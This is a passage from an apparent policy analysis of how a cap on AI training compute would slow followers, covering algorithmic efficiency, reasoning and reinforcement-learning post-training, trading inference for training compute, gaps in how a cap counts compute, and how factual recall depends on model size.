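Excluding the thirteen, the share of innovations that survive a 10^21 FLOP limit falls from half to under a third. None of the newest innovations survives that limit, and only one survives a limit of 10^22. A strict limit would therefore have blocked much more of recent research than the headline figure suggests.

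A cap of 10^24 FLOP on single runs would not have blocked any innovation on the list, since none used that much compute even in total. If the trend continues, the median total for innovations that need training runs will reach about 10^24 FLOP in 2028. Researchers usually spread such a total over many runs, so most individual experiments would still be legal.

The catalogue is harder to interpret for a limit on total compute. It leaves out failed ideas, most later tests at larger scale and the earlier work each paper built on, so the true total was higher. But the researchers worked while compute was fairly plentiful, and Barnett expects that under scarcity they would run smaller experiments and abandon weak ideas sooner. The amount they used therefore doesn't show how little they could have used. Barnett also had no access to the private methods of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and he left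 out post-training.

### Methods that pay off in large runs

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest post in Epoch AI's newsletter, Josephson (2025) is less optimistic about research with little compute. He divides innovations into compute-dependent ones, his term for the scale-dependent kind, and compute-independent ones, which save about the same proportion of compute in runs of any size. He adds that compute-dependent methods can even harm small runs.

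*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, University of Chicago, 2025) estimates gains of 20× to 50× from the Transformer, 7× to 11× from mixture-of-experts designs, and about 5× to 7× from sparse attention, in which the model relates each token to only some of the earlier ones. It classifies all three as compute-dependent. Two compute-independent methods, RoPE (a newer way of marking the order of tokens) and layer normalization (which rescales numbers inside the network), gave about 1.7× each.

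Josephson estimates that compute-dependent methods account for "perhaps ~99%" of the historical gain. That looks too high, since the figures in the paper give 86% to 89% on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar share using a different method.

He also says that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, but this is wrong for the Transformer. The lower estimate of its gain, 20×, comes from the original paper, in which a Transformer trained with 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP matched a translation system that had used 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP. A cap of 10^24 FLOP is about 300,000 times the compute of that Transformer run. A method whose advantage grows with scale can show a clear advantage in a small experiment, and Sanderson and colleagues themselves note that researchers may often identify compute-dependent methods in small experiments first.

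Their own training tests don't resolve this, because the models were too small to benefit from the two compute-dependent methods tested. They trained versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, changing one method at a time, and measured how soon each version reached the loss of the unmodified model. The two compute-dependent methods made the smaller model much less efficient and the larger one slightly less efficient.

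More surprisingly, the compute-independent methods helped less as the model grew. Together with FlashAttention, which mainly saves time rather than operations, they saved 3.5× on the smaller model but only 1.8× on the larger one. Josephson's essay gives only the 3.5× figure. The two models are too close in size to show what would happen at 10^24 FLOP, but the drop is a reason not to assume that savings from a small experiment will carry over to a much larger run.

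Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might accelerate its own development, objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. He pointed out that progress hadn't slowed even though fewer of the world's training runs were near the frontier. Josephson replied that "small" now means dozens or hundreds of H100 chips at a leading developer, far more than independent researchers can get. His reply applies to academics more than to a capped company that can still rent a few hundred chips.

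Josephson's real-world test is DeepSeek-V3. Its training took 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800 chips, which have slower memory and connections than the H100. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million GPU-hours on H100s and performed no better. Because DeepSeek faced export controls, Josephson reads this as evidence that better algorithms can partly make up for limited hardware.

However, this comparison covers only final training runs, not the compute DeepSeek used to find its methods. Barnett's catalogue lists five innovations that DeepSeek developed itself, and the published experiments behind them used about 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP in total, roughly a sixth of V3's training compute. Three of these innovations are among the five most compute-intensive entries in the catalogue. It is much clearer that DeepSeek saved compute on its final run than on research, so its example is good evidence about a cap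 on single runs but poor evidence about a limit on total compute.

### If research compute stopped growing

Ho and Whitfill set out a model that gives a rough idea of what a limit on total compute might do. In it, better algorithms become harder to find as the easy ones run out, so research effort has to keep growing for progress to stay at the same rate. Under steady growth:

growth in efficiency = r × (0.67 × growth in compute + 0.33 × growth in staff)

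Growth rates here are natural logarithms of the yearly multiple, so 3× a year is 1.1. For OpenAI after late 2022, Ho and Whitfill use growth rates of 1.3 for compute and 0.85 for staff, which makes total effort grow at 1.15. If compute stopped growing while staff kept growing at 0.85, effort would grow at only 0.28, about a quarter as fast. In the long run, efficiency growth would slow in the same proportion, so a gain of 3× a year would fall to 1.3×, and one of 10× to about 1.8×.

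The fall would be gradual. The table solves their equation for the 500-fold gap in the worked example, which Ho and Whitfill didn't consider.

| Rate when the limit begins | Research compute keeps growing | Research compute frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 5.7 years | 14 to 18 years |
| 10× a year | 2.7 years | 4.6 to 6.5 years |

The longer times assume that doubling research effort doubles the rate of finding improvements. The shorter times assume that much of the extra effort duplicates other work, so doubling effort speeds discovery only 1.4-fold. Because research gained less from the earlier growth in that case, it slows less abruptly when the growth ends.

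In this model, freezing total research compute roughly doubles or triples the wait. Capping only single runs doesn't have that effect, because the follower can keep adding experiments. The direction of the freeze's effect is more believable than the estimated number of years. Ho and Whitfill inferred the 0.67 weight on compute from compute's share of research spending, which they guessed was 59% to 75%, rather than from measurements of what experiments contribute. The growth figures come from one leading company, and the model excludes ideas from outside that company.

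### AI systems that do the research

AI could make up for some of the missing compute by getting more research out of each experiment. In the same model, AI tools that doubled the staff's output, with compute unchanged, would raise total research effort by only 26%. If algorithmic progress sped up in proportion, a rate of 3× a year would become 4×, and a rate of 10× would become 18×, at least at first.

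Some economists think compute would limit progress more than that, because planning can't replace experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives an example in which compute stays fixed and the supply of superintelligent AI researchers is unlimited. Under one standard economic formula, progress could then never exceed about 30 times its present pace. Even at that pace, a 5.7-year wait would shrink to about ten weeks.

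Present systems are far from that. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, although Anthropic's own models made the ratings. The company also reported no sustained twofold acceleration. Both findings can be true because Claude can lead a piece of work without speeding up the whole programme, and experiments still take time to run.

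Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when this help would produce the self-sustaining acceleration that Tadepalli simulated. Such acceleration needs no growth in staff or compute, so it could in principle happen even under a total limit. In their basic model, better algorithms change how hard the remaining improvements are to find, and they also produce more capable AI models, which help with the search. Progress accelerates by itself if a 1% gain in efficiency raises the pace of new improvements by more than 1%, counting both effects.

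For AI progress to accelerate by itself, they calculate that each extra point of capability on the ECI would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual figure since coding agents arrived is about 9%. They infer that progress isn't yet accelerating by itself, but that the feedback has been getting stronger. The 9% comes from reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, and that speedup may not carry over to research as a whole. In a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two of the nine economists call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

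During a pause, how much AI speeds up a follower's research would depend on whether the follower can use the paused model. If 9% per point is right, a model eight points better roughly doubles research productivity, and eight points was about the gap between the best open and closed models in early 2026. A follower with access to the paused model gets that help at once, but no more until it builds something better. A follower without access has to rely on its own models, so its research would speed up as it closed the gap. In both cases, its research would be most productive near the end of the catch-up and after it, so AI assistance may matter more for moving past the paused frontier than for reaching it.

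Forecasts of where this leads differ widely. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, simulate full automation of software research along with 5% automation in other sectors, and growth becomes explosive within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough. But part of the feedback in their model comes from a richer economy paying for more research, and a cap on total compute would stop developers from spending that money on more compute. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* instead predicts closer to linear progress, because adding agents and compute brings more repetition and waste. In the Epoch AI essay on software progress, Ho leans towards strong compute bottlenecks but still gives a roughly 15% chance that automating AI research would produce something like a 100,000-fold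 gain in one year, enough to close even the widest gap considered here.

AI systems that do research also use compute. Under a cap on training runs, a follower could still run as many of these systems as its chips allow. A limit on total compute, including inference, would force it to choose between running more of them and running more of the experiments they propose.

### Experiments on compute-starved research

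Ho and Whitfill think theory and statistics on past progress have yielded most of what they can with existing data. The statistics come from very few companies. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), for example, uses data from four developers to estimate how far researchers can substitute for compute. Ho and Whitfill therefore propose experiments. The most direct would randomly assign compute budgets to researchers and compare how much each group improves its algorithms. If groups with a tenth of the compute made nearly as much progress, a total limit would slow followers much less than the model above implies.

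They also want tests of how well methods found in small runs work in larger ones, and of how much progress comes from data. Patel and Han's comparison of old and new datasets is a small version of the data test. The random-budget experiment would test what happens to software progress when researchers are short of compute, which Ho still listed in February 2026 among the questions that needed study.

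Ho and Whitfill worry that only a few companies could afford to test methods at frontier scale. To evaluate a compute cap, however, the tests only need to go up to the cap. A full-size run at 10^24 FLOP costs a few million dollars, so a government considering that limit could pay for a series of them. The groups would need to work for months on problems without published solutions, because otherwise the experiment would mostly measure how well they read the literature.

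Developers could settle part of the question more easily by publishing figures they already have. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to report how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and running models, and what share of technical advances AI produced. With several years of such figures, outsiders could check whether efficiency gains slow when a developer's experiment compute grows less than usual.

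## Post-training and longer reasoning under a training cap

A developer that has trained a model up to its compute cap can still improve the model. It can fine-tune the model on examples of good work, have it practise on tasks with checkable answers, connect it to tools such as a web browser, or let it reason for longer before answering. Fine-tuning and practice take more training compute, though usually little compared with the main training run. Tools and longer reasoning mostly use compute while the model is running, which a training cap doesn't cover.

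*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed ways to improve a trained model that were available before reasoning models, such as tools, better prompts and picking the best of several answers. It expressed each method's benefit as the increase in training compute that would have improved performance as much. Most methods were worth more than a 5-fold increase and some more than 20-fold, while fine-tuning typically cost under 1% as much as the original training. Different methods helped on different tasks, so their gains don't simply multiply.

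### What reasoning training added

The biggest later gain came from reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. In a typical form of reinforcement learning, the model writes perhaps 16 attempts at a problem and a program checks the answers. Training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. If every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from that problem, so it has to be good enough at the start to succeed sometimes.

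In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the gain from reasoning training. They fitted a curve relating pre-training compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's GPT models, then used it to estimate that GPT-4o would have needed about 9× more compute to match o1 on GPQA. A similar comparison of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave results between 1× and 100×, with a central estimate of 10×. This comparison assumes that the newer model is the older one with reasoning training added.

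For the Claude models, the training itself and the longer thinking contributed about equally, which would be roughly 3× each. The longer thinking takes much more compute to run. Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and switching it on multiplied that by another 10 to 20. About a tenth of the benchmarks Ho and Berg checked showed essentially no gain from reasoning. Models barely improved at creative writing or at guessing where someone took a photograph.

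### Why GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold with each generation. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue that trend. Instead, OpenAI very likely used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which it released earlier the same year.

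Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to post-training becoming a much better use of compute. Most developers had been spending about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training, so they could triple post-training while barely increasing their total compute. With the new reasoning methods, this helped at least as much as tripling pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training performs as well as one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the old kind.

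OpenAI could presumably have built an even better model by giving GPT-4.5 the same treatment. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, experiment compute and training tasks to do this on such a large model, and faced pressure from competitors to release something soon.

GPT-5 is encouraging for developers under a cap on single runs, but less so for those under a limit on total compute. Its final run was smaller, but OpenAI's spending on research compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing the model probably took more compute overall.

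### A single step or a continuing rate

Followers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba already train reasoning models, so they can't get the first tenfold improvement again and can only hope for further gains of the same kind.

So far the gains have continued. Epoch AI reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since o1, compared with 6 points a year among models without reasoning. A single improvement would have raised scores once without changing how fast they rose afterward. However, developers were also increasing the compute for reinforcement learning very quickly. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* estimated that if this compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would soon make up most of the training compute, and could then grow only as fast as training compute overall, about 4× a year. Under a fixed cap, reinforcement learning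 compute couldn't grow beyond that point.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the GPU-hours spent on pre-training. If the cap covers both stages, a developer starting from that split could increase reinforcement learning tenfold by cutting pre-training by about a third. A second tenfold increase would exceed the cap. On this reading, a capped developer can make such a large increase only once, and any continuing gain has to come from better methods and better practice tasks.

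The faster progress is also uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three measures concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check answers. It found none on a fourth measure, based on WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools. However, the fourth measure has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

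### How returns to reinforcement learning level off

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how a model's success rate rises with reinforcement learning. They found that an S-shaped curve fits well:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting success rate and A is its ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the success rate rises. Their largest run used 100,000 GPU-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters, and the curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half.

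A capped developer can still raise the ceiling. Computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised A from 0.52 to 0.61 on held-out mathematics problems. Most other changes that Khatri and colleagues tried affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling but barely changed the ceiling. Some methods that looked best in short runs did worse in long ones, so a developer that can only do short runs may choose a worse method.

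Few runs get far enough to show where the ceiling is. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model either on mathematics alone or on mathematics and code, then nearly doubled the compute. The mathematics-only model kept gaining about the same amount for each proportional increase in compute, while the other began to level off. Predictions were reliable for mathematics but less so for coding and planning. Meta describes a similarly steady trend for its Muse Spark model, as does Microsoft AI (2026) for MAI-Thinking-1 over many thousands of training steps. Even on such a trend, each further gain of the same size takes ten times as much compute as the last.

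The base model also affects how much reinforcement-learning compute is needed. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a much larger mixture-of-experts model matched and then passed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth as much, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024).

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined this dependence in chess models of up to a billion parameters. Models with a lower loss before reinforcement learning were stronger after it, and models pre-trained on more games gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. A language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. So a cap that limits pre-training also reduces what reinforcement learning can add.

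In a statistical fit to the chess results, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% to 28% as the models grew. The compute budgets studied went no higher than 10^21 FLOP, a thousandth of a 10^24 FLOP cap, so the best share for a real capped run could be quite different.

### Thinking for longer instead of training more

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord uses charts that OpenAI published for its reasoning models to compare the returns to reinforcement learning and inference compute. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raises a model's score on the AIME mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raises it only from about 33% to 66%. Reinforcement learning compute would have to grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from a hundredfold increase in inference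 compute. One reason for the lower returns to reinforcement learning is that a long attempt at a problem yields little information beyond whether the answer was right, whereas in pre-training the model learns from every token.

Ord also cites estimates that 1,000 times more inference compute makes up for 100 times less training compute. At that rate, a follower could offset a 10-fold training gap by using about 32 times as much inference compute per task, and the 500-fold gap in the worked example by using about 11,000 times as much.

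The exchange works only while scores keep rising with longer reasoning, and Ord notes that some models stop improving well before 80%. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, points out that reinforcement learning has let models do tasks that no amount of inference compute made possible before. It also treats the 10,000-fold figure with caution because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the charts' compute axes, there were few data points, and the recipe developed by Khatri and colleagues improved scores more than twice as steeply as an older one. If OpenAI's methods have improved that much since o1, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning may now help about as much as a tenfold increase in inference.

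### How quickly the cost of reasoning falls

A follower that makes up for less training with more inference has to pay for the extra inference on every task, but the price falls quickly. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) combined benchmark results with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They counted all the tokens a model used on a test, so a model with a low price per token didn't look cheap if it needed a lot of tokens. The table gives their estimates of how much the price of a fixed score fell each year, with 90% intervals in brackets. SWE-bench Verified consists of real software problems from GitHub.

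| Benchmark | All models | Open-weight models | Open-weight models, without hardware gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3× (2.4–11.5) | 4.6× (2.2–9.6) | 3.2× (1.5–6.8) |
| Mock AIME | 11.7× (5.3–25.9) | 4.7× (1.9–11.3) | 3.3× (1.4–7.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7× (0.7–32.2) | – | – |

Competition keeps the price of running open-weight models close to the cost of the hardware, so the last column gives the best estimate of algorithmic progress, about 3× a year. Tadepalli notes that this is close to the rate for pre-training. But the table covers only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. Across all open-weight models, the price of a given GPQA score fell only 1.2× a year, less than cheaper hardware alone would explain.

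Prices fell fastest for the group of models that scored highest on GPQA, by a factor of 31 a year, compared with 1.7 for the weakest group. That helps followers near the frontier, though cheaper models may also have been tuned more heavily for the test.

A follower might match the paused model but need 100 times as much inference per task. If inference prices fell 5× to 10× a year, the follower's price per task would reach the paused model's original price in two to three years. The follower would get the full benefit of cheaper chips, because the cap limits only training FLOP.

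During the period Gundlach and colleagues studied, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks also rose 3× to 18× a year, as developers spent more per task to reach higher scores. Holding price fixed cuts the rate of progress by about half on GPQA and by much less on the other two tests. Part of the apparent algorithmic progress on GPQA therefore came from paying for more reasoning.

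### When a single success is enough

Scher and Shah disagreed about whether this shift of cost from training to use matters. That depends on how often someone needs the task done. Ord is mainly concerned with companies that serve many users and have to pay for the extra reasoning every time. Epoch AI gives the example of a difficult programming job that costs $50,000 when an AI first manages it. Few customers would pay that, but a government or a well-funded criminal group might need to pay it only once. At the fastest rate of price decline, the job would cost $500 two years later. But a follower that wants thousands of AI researchers working around the clock would face the cost immediately.

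Even an unlimited budget doesn't guarantee success. Cheng and colleagues gave their models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. On the BoxNet puzzle, the Qwen base model solved 3.8% of problems on a single attempt and 34% within 1,024. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, those figures rose to 9.9% and 51%. More often, though, training raised the single-attempt success rate but lowered the number of problems the model could solve within 1,024 attempts. Shen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning barely changed how many puzzles their larger chess models could solve within 16 attempts, and that more pre-training was often the better way to raise that number.

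These results suggest that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally, although on hard chess puzzles it also brought out correct moves that the model had almost never chosen before. Still, a capped follower might match the paused model's ordinary benchmark scores while the paused model, given enough attempts, could solve more of the hardest problems. Extra attempts help only if someone can tell which one succeeded. That is easy for a software exploit, which either works or doesn't, and much harder for a research plan.

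### What the cap counts

How much a developer can gain from post-training depends on the wording of the cap. If it covers only pre-training, developers can scale up reinforcement learning without limit. By Ord's figures, matching a tenfold increase in pre-training takes 1,000 times more reinforcement learning. For a model pre-trained with 10^24 FLOP and then trained in R1-Zero's proportions, that is about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the 10^25 FLOP the larger pre-training run would have used. If each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning now raises scores twice as much as Ord's figures imply, about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP would be enough, and the exemption would undermine the cap.

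A cap that includes reinforcement learning also has to specify which operations count. In the setup used by Khatri and colleagues, some chips only generate attempts, as they would for a paying user, and others update the model. As a rule of thumb, generating a token takes about a third as many operations as learning from it. Leaving the attempts out of the count would therefore omit a quarter of the compute if the developer trained on all of them, and most of it if the developer trained on only the best few.

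Models trained before a cap could be its largest loophole. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which already exists, took almost 10^25 FLOP to train. If a 10^24 FLOP cap applied only to new training, a follower could start from that model and add 10^24 FLOP of post-training. It would avoid the tenfold cut in training compute that a strict cap is meant to impose, and much of the resulting delay. Between May and December 2025, DeepSeek gained about four index points while adding only about 2 × 10^23 FLOP to its total training compute, so a useful improvement can fit well within that allowance.

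Davidson and colleagues warned that post-training may be hard to govern because so many people could improve an existing frontier model. MIRI's draft international agreement includes a separate limit on post-training for this reason. Such a limit would have to apply to the total of all later training on the same model, or a developer could keep improving it through a series of permitted runs.

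## Knowledge, breadth and other abilities that depend on size

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, scores 1.66 on the capability scale of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, just above the original GPT-4 at 1.60. But it recalls fewer obscure facts. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), it answered 55% of questions about such facts correctly, compared with 69% for GPT-4 and 62% for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. A capped developer could likewise match the paused frontier in overall capability with a model that holds fewer facts.

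### One budget for parameters and text

Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a developer could train 93 billion active parameters on 1.8 trillion tokens, or 10 billion on about 17 trillion. The larger model is close to the Chinchilla-optimal balance of parameters and training tokens. The smaller one takes much less compute to run.

The best way to split compute between parameters and training text depends on what the model is for. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) trained models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters on fixed compute budgets. At a given budget, the models that did best on knowledge questions had more parameters and were trained on less text than those that did best on code. This difference remained when the relevant material made up the same share of the training text, perhaps because facts are harder to compress than code. However, the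 difference shrank at larger budgets, and the largest budget tested was about 300 times smaller than a 10^24 FLOP cap.

Sparse models ease the trade-off, because only active parameters count towards the cap. A model shaped like Kimi K2, with a trillion parameters but 32 billion active, could train on 5.2 trillion tokens within the cap, about a third as many as K2 trained on. The developer still needs enough chip memory to hold all the parameters.

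### How much a parameter can store

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) reports experiments that trained models on invented biographies with random birth dates, universities and employers. A model can't work out random details, so its accuracy gives a minimum for the number of bits it has stored. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when training presented each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit when it presented each fact 100 times. Capacity barely depended on the model's design. A dense model stored only 1.3 times as much as a sparse model of the same total size with 32 experts, which used 8.8% of its parameters for each token.

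Later work gives figures of the same order. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured about 3.6 bits per parameter on random data. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) reports that capacity scales similarly when some facts are much more common than others, as they are in real text.

At 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain together. Real models of that size recall far less. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that structured knowledge takes up most of a model's capacity, leaving orders of magnitude less room for arbitrary facts than the parameter count suggests.

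The need to repeat facts during training also limits how much a model can learn, and a compute cap tightens that limit. A run on 1.8 trillion tokens can repeat only 1.8 billion tokens of material 1,000 times, which is less than English Wikipedia's 4.5 billion words. Common facts are repeated enough anyway because many web pages state them, but rare facts aren't, so a large model trained on little text may have capacity that it can't fill.

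### Recall rises with size and hardly with time

Li's test has 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, on topics such as the founding years of institutions and the research fields of little-known computer scientists. Across 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. For sparse models, total parameters predicted the score better than active parameters.

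On Li's questions, scores for models of a given size rose by only 0.13 points a month between September 2023 and June 2026, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, they rose by about 2 points a month. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's factual test, the rise was as slight as on Li's questions, at 0.03 points a month, though only ten models had usable scores.

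Li says he produced the first version in about four days with AI agents and posted it without review. *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, an independent re-analysis, flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong. Correcting the problems cut the estimated size of GPT-5.5 from nearly 10 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion, so the test can't reliably measure the size of closed models. But the finding about time held up in every check, and it still holds now that Li has removed 89 questions and changed the scoring.

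Comparisons within model families also show the effect of size. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 failed to store 85% of the tested facts, while the 27-billion-parameter version failed to store 23%. On Li's test, GPT-4o scored 65%, ten points above GPT-4o-mini. But the test counts a refusal as a failure, which can distort comparisons between closed models. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51%, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73%. Li thinks this is mostly because the newer model refused to answer far more often.

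The next table applies Li's fitted line to three models that fall under a 10^24 FLOP cap. The storage column assumes 2 bits per parameter, reduced 1.3-fold for the sparse model.

| Model under the cap | Total parameters | Training tokens | Theoretical storage | Predicted recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small dense model | 10 billion | 17 trillion | 20 billion bits | 40% |
| Large dense model | 93 billion | 1.8 trillion | 190 billion bits | 56% |
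| Sparse model shaped like Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 5.2 trillion | 1.5 trillion bits | 72% |

GPT-5.5 scored 83% and Claude Fable 5 scored 80.5%. The sparse model would come much closer to those scores than either dense model. However, Li's line doesn't account for the amount of training text, so it may overestimate the score of a model trained on so little. Individual models also typically score within eight points of the line.

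Recall seems likely to keep depending on parameter count. Li's regression implies that the number of parameters needed for a given score falls only about 1.3× a year, or 1.8× at the top of the interval. Recall depends less strictly on training compute, because sparse designs let a developer add parameters without adding operations. *Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) found that memorisation kept improving as the number of experts grew and active parameters stayed fixed. How far a capped developer could take this is uncertain. Kimi K2 already has hundreds of experts, many more than the 32 that Allen-Zhu and Li tested.

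### Looking facts up, and teaching them better

A model with a search tool doesn't need to remember a museum's founding year. A training cap doesn't cover search, and Li cites work by Mallen and colleagues in which models failed to recall facts about less popular subjects but succeeded when they could look them up. Li also warns that a model with search could score well on his test without having stored the answers.

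*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) takes this idea to an extreme by training small models on text with the names disguised, so that they learn few facts. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way answered 3.9% of the questions on LAMA, a test of factual recall, compared with 34.7% for an ordinary version. When given the relevant text, these models were better than ordinary ones at judging how likely their answers were to be right. Search could remove most of a small model's disadvantage on explicit questions that a document answers.

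Search helps less when nobody has asked the question. An engineer who remembers an obscure failure in a similar design may notice a danger without looking for it, whereas a model that relies on search needs a reason to search for it. The model also has to choose between conflicting sources, and it has less basis for judging them if it has little stored knowledge of the subject. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) found that small models which could almost never name a book's author still preferred the right name to a random wrong one in at least half of cases. This is only weak evidence that such models can judge sources, since guessing would also be right half the time.

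Another objection is that models already store most facts but fail to retrieve them. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* estimates that frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts it tested. They failed to recall 26–34% directly, but only 11–12% when they could reason first. Better training in recall might therefore help a capped model too, but it can't recover facts the model never stored. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, those made up nearly a quarter of the total. On Li's hardest level, which covers the most obscure facts, even the best models answered only 22–28%, and reasoning brought no gain.

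Better data could also help a model use its capacity more efficiently. In one of Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, seven out of eight training tokens were junk, and the model stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as it did without the junk. When the useful text was marked with a special token, much as a web address marks a page from Wikipedia, the model lost only about half of that knowledge. A developer could also have a model rewrite rare facts many times, but this uses part of the token budget, and the developer has to decide in advance which facts are worth repeating.

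Li attributes the flat trend to a physical limit on storage, but lack of effort could explain part of it. Developers compete mainly on reasoning and code, and a reader of the re-analysis doubted that training on very obscure facts is worthwhile. Small models also recall less than they could hold in theory, so there is room for improvement. If lack of effort is the reason, recall at a fixed size could rise once capped developers had to work on it. Nobody seems to have shown this yet on a broad range of real facts.

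### Unusual subjects and rare languages

Size matters for unusual subjects because they seldom appear in training text. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from broad fields with millions of publications to narrow ones with fewer than 50. An automated system checked whether the references existed and whether their details were right. For 16 dense models with known sizes, they fitted:

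quality = σ(α × log P + β × log S + γ)

P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, σ is an S-shaped function from 0 to 1, and α, β and γ are constants. The formula explains 60% of the variation across the models and 74–94% within each of the four families.

On the middle part of the curve, Llama models scored about 22 points higher out of 100 with a tenfold increase in size, but only about 8 points higher on topics with ten times as many publications. By that rough comparison, a model ten times larger does as well on a topic with 600 times fewer publications. Qwen3-8B averaged 5 points out of 100. A small model can therefore look competent on popular subjects and start inventing references on slightly less common ones.

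Search is an obvious remedy, since a library catalogue can confirm whether a paper exists. The evidence suggests that models working without search have the same lasting need for parameters here as they do for facts. That evidence doesn't measure whether a model can reason well about an unusual subject once it has the right papers.

Rare languages probably follow a similar pattern, but the evidence is weaker. Qwen3-235B-A22B lost to the much larger DeepSeek-V3 on INCLUDE, a multilingual test, but beat it on two others. The choice of training text could explain the loss as easily as size. Roberts and colleagues found that the contrast between knowledge and code was sharper when they looked only at Python. They suggest that models of the size they trained may be too small to compress less common programming languages, and say this needs more research. A developer could improve performance in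 a particular rare language by collecting or generating more text in it, so some of the present gap may exist because developers have put little effort into closing it. Doing this for hundreds of languages within one capped run would be harder.

### Unfamiliar problems

Sparse designs help less with reasoning than with memory. As Jelassi and colleagues added experts, reasoning performance levelled off while memorisation continued to improve. They also prove that no number of experts of a given width can solve certain graph problems that a slightly wider dense model can solve. Width adds active parameters, which do count towards a training cap. However, GPQA scores at a fixed model size have risen quickly, so most of the reasoning that benchmarks measure doesn't seem to need a larger model.

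Problems unlike those in the training data are a harder test. WeirdML gives models 19 deliberately unusual machine learning tasks. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML. The first to do so, Llama 3.1 405B, used nearly twice GPT-4's training compute. By then, DeepSeek-V2 had matched one version of GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index with a twentieth of GPT-4's training compute. So even when a follower needs less compute to match a model on a broad index, it may not need less on unfamiliar tasks, at least at first.

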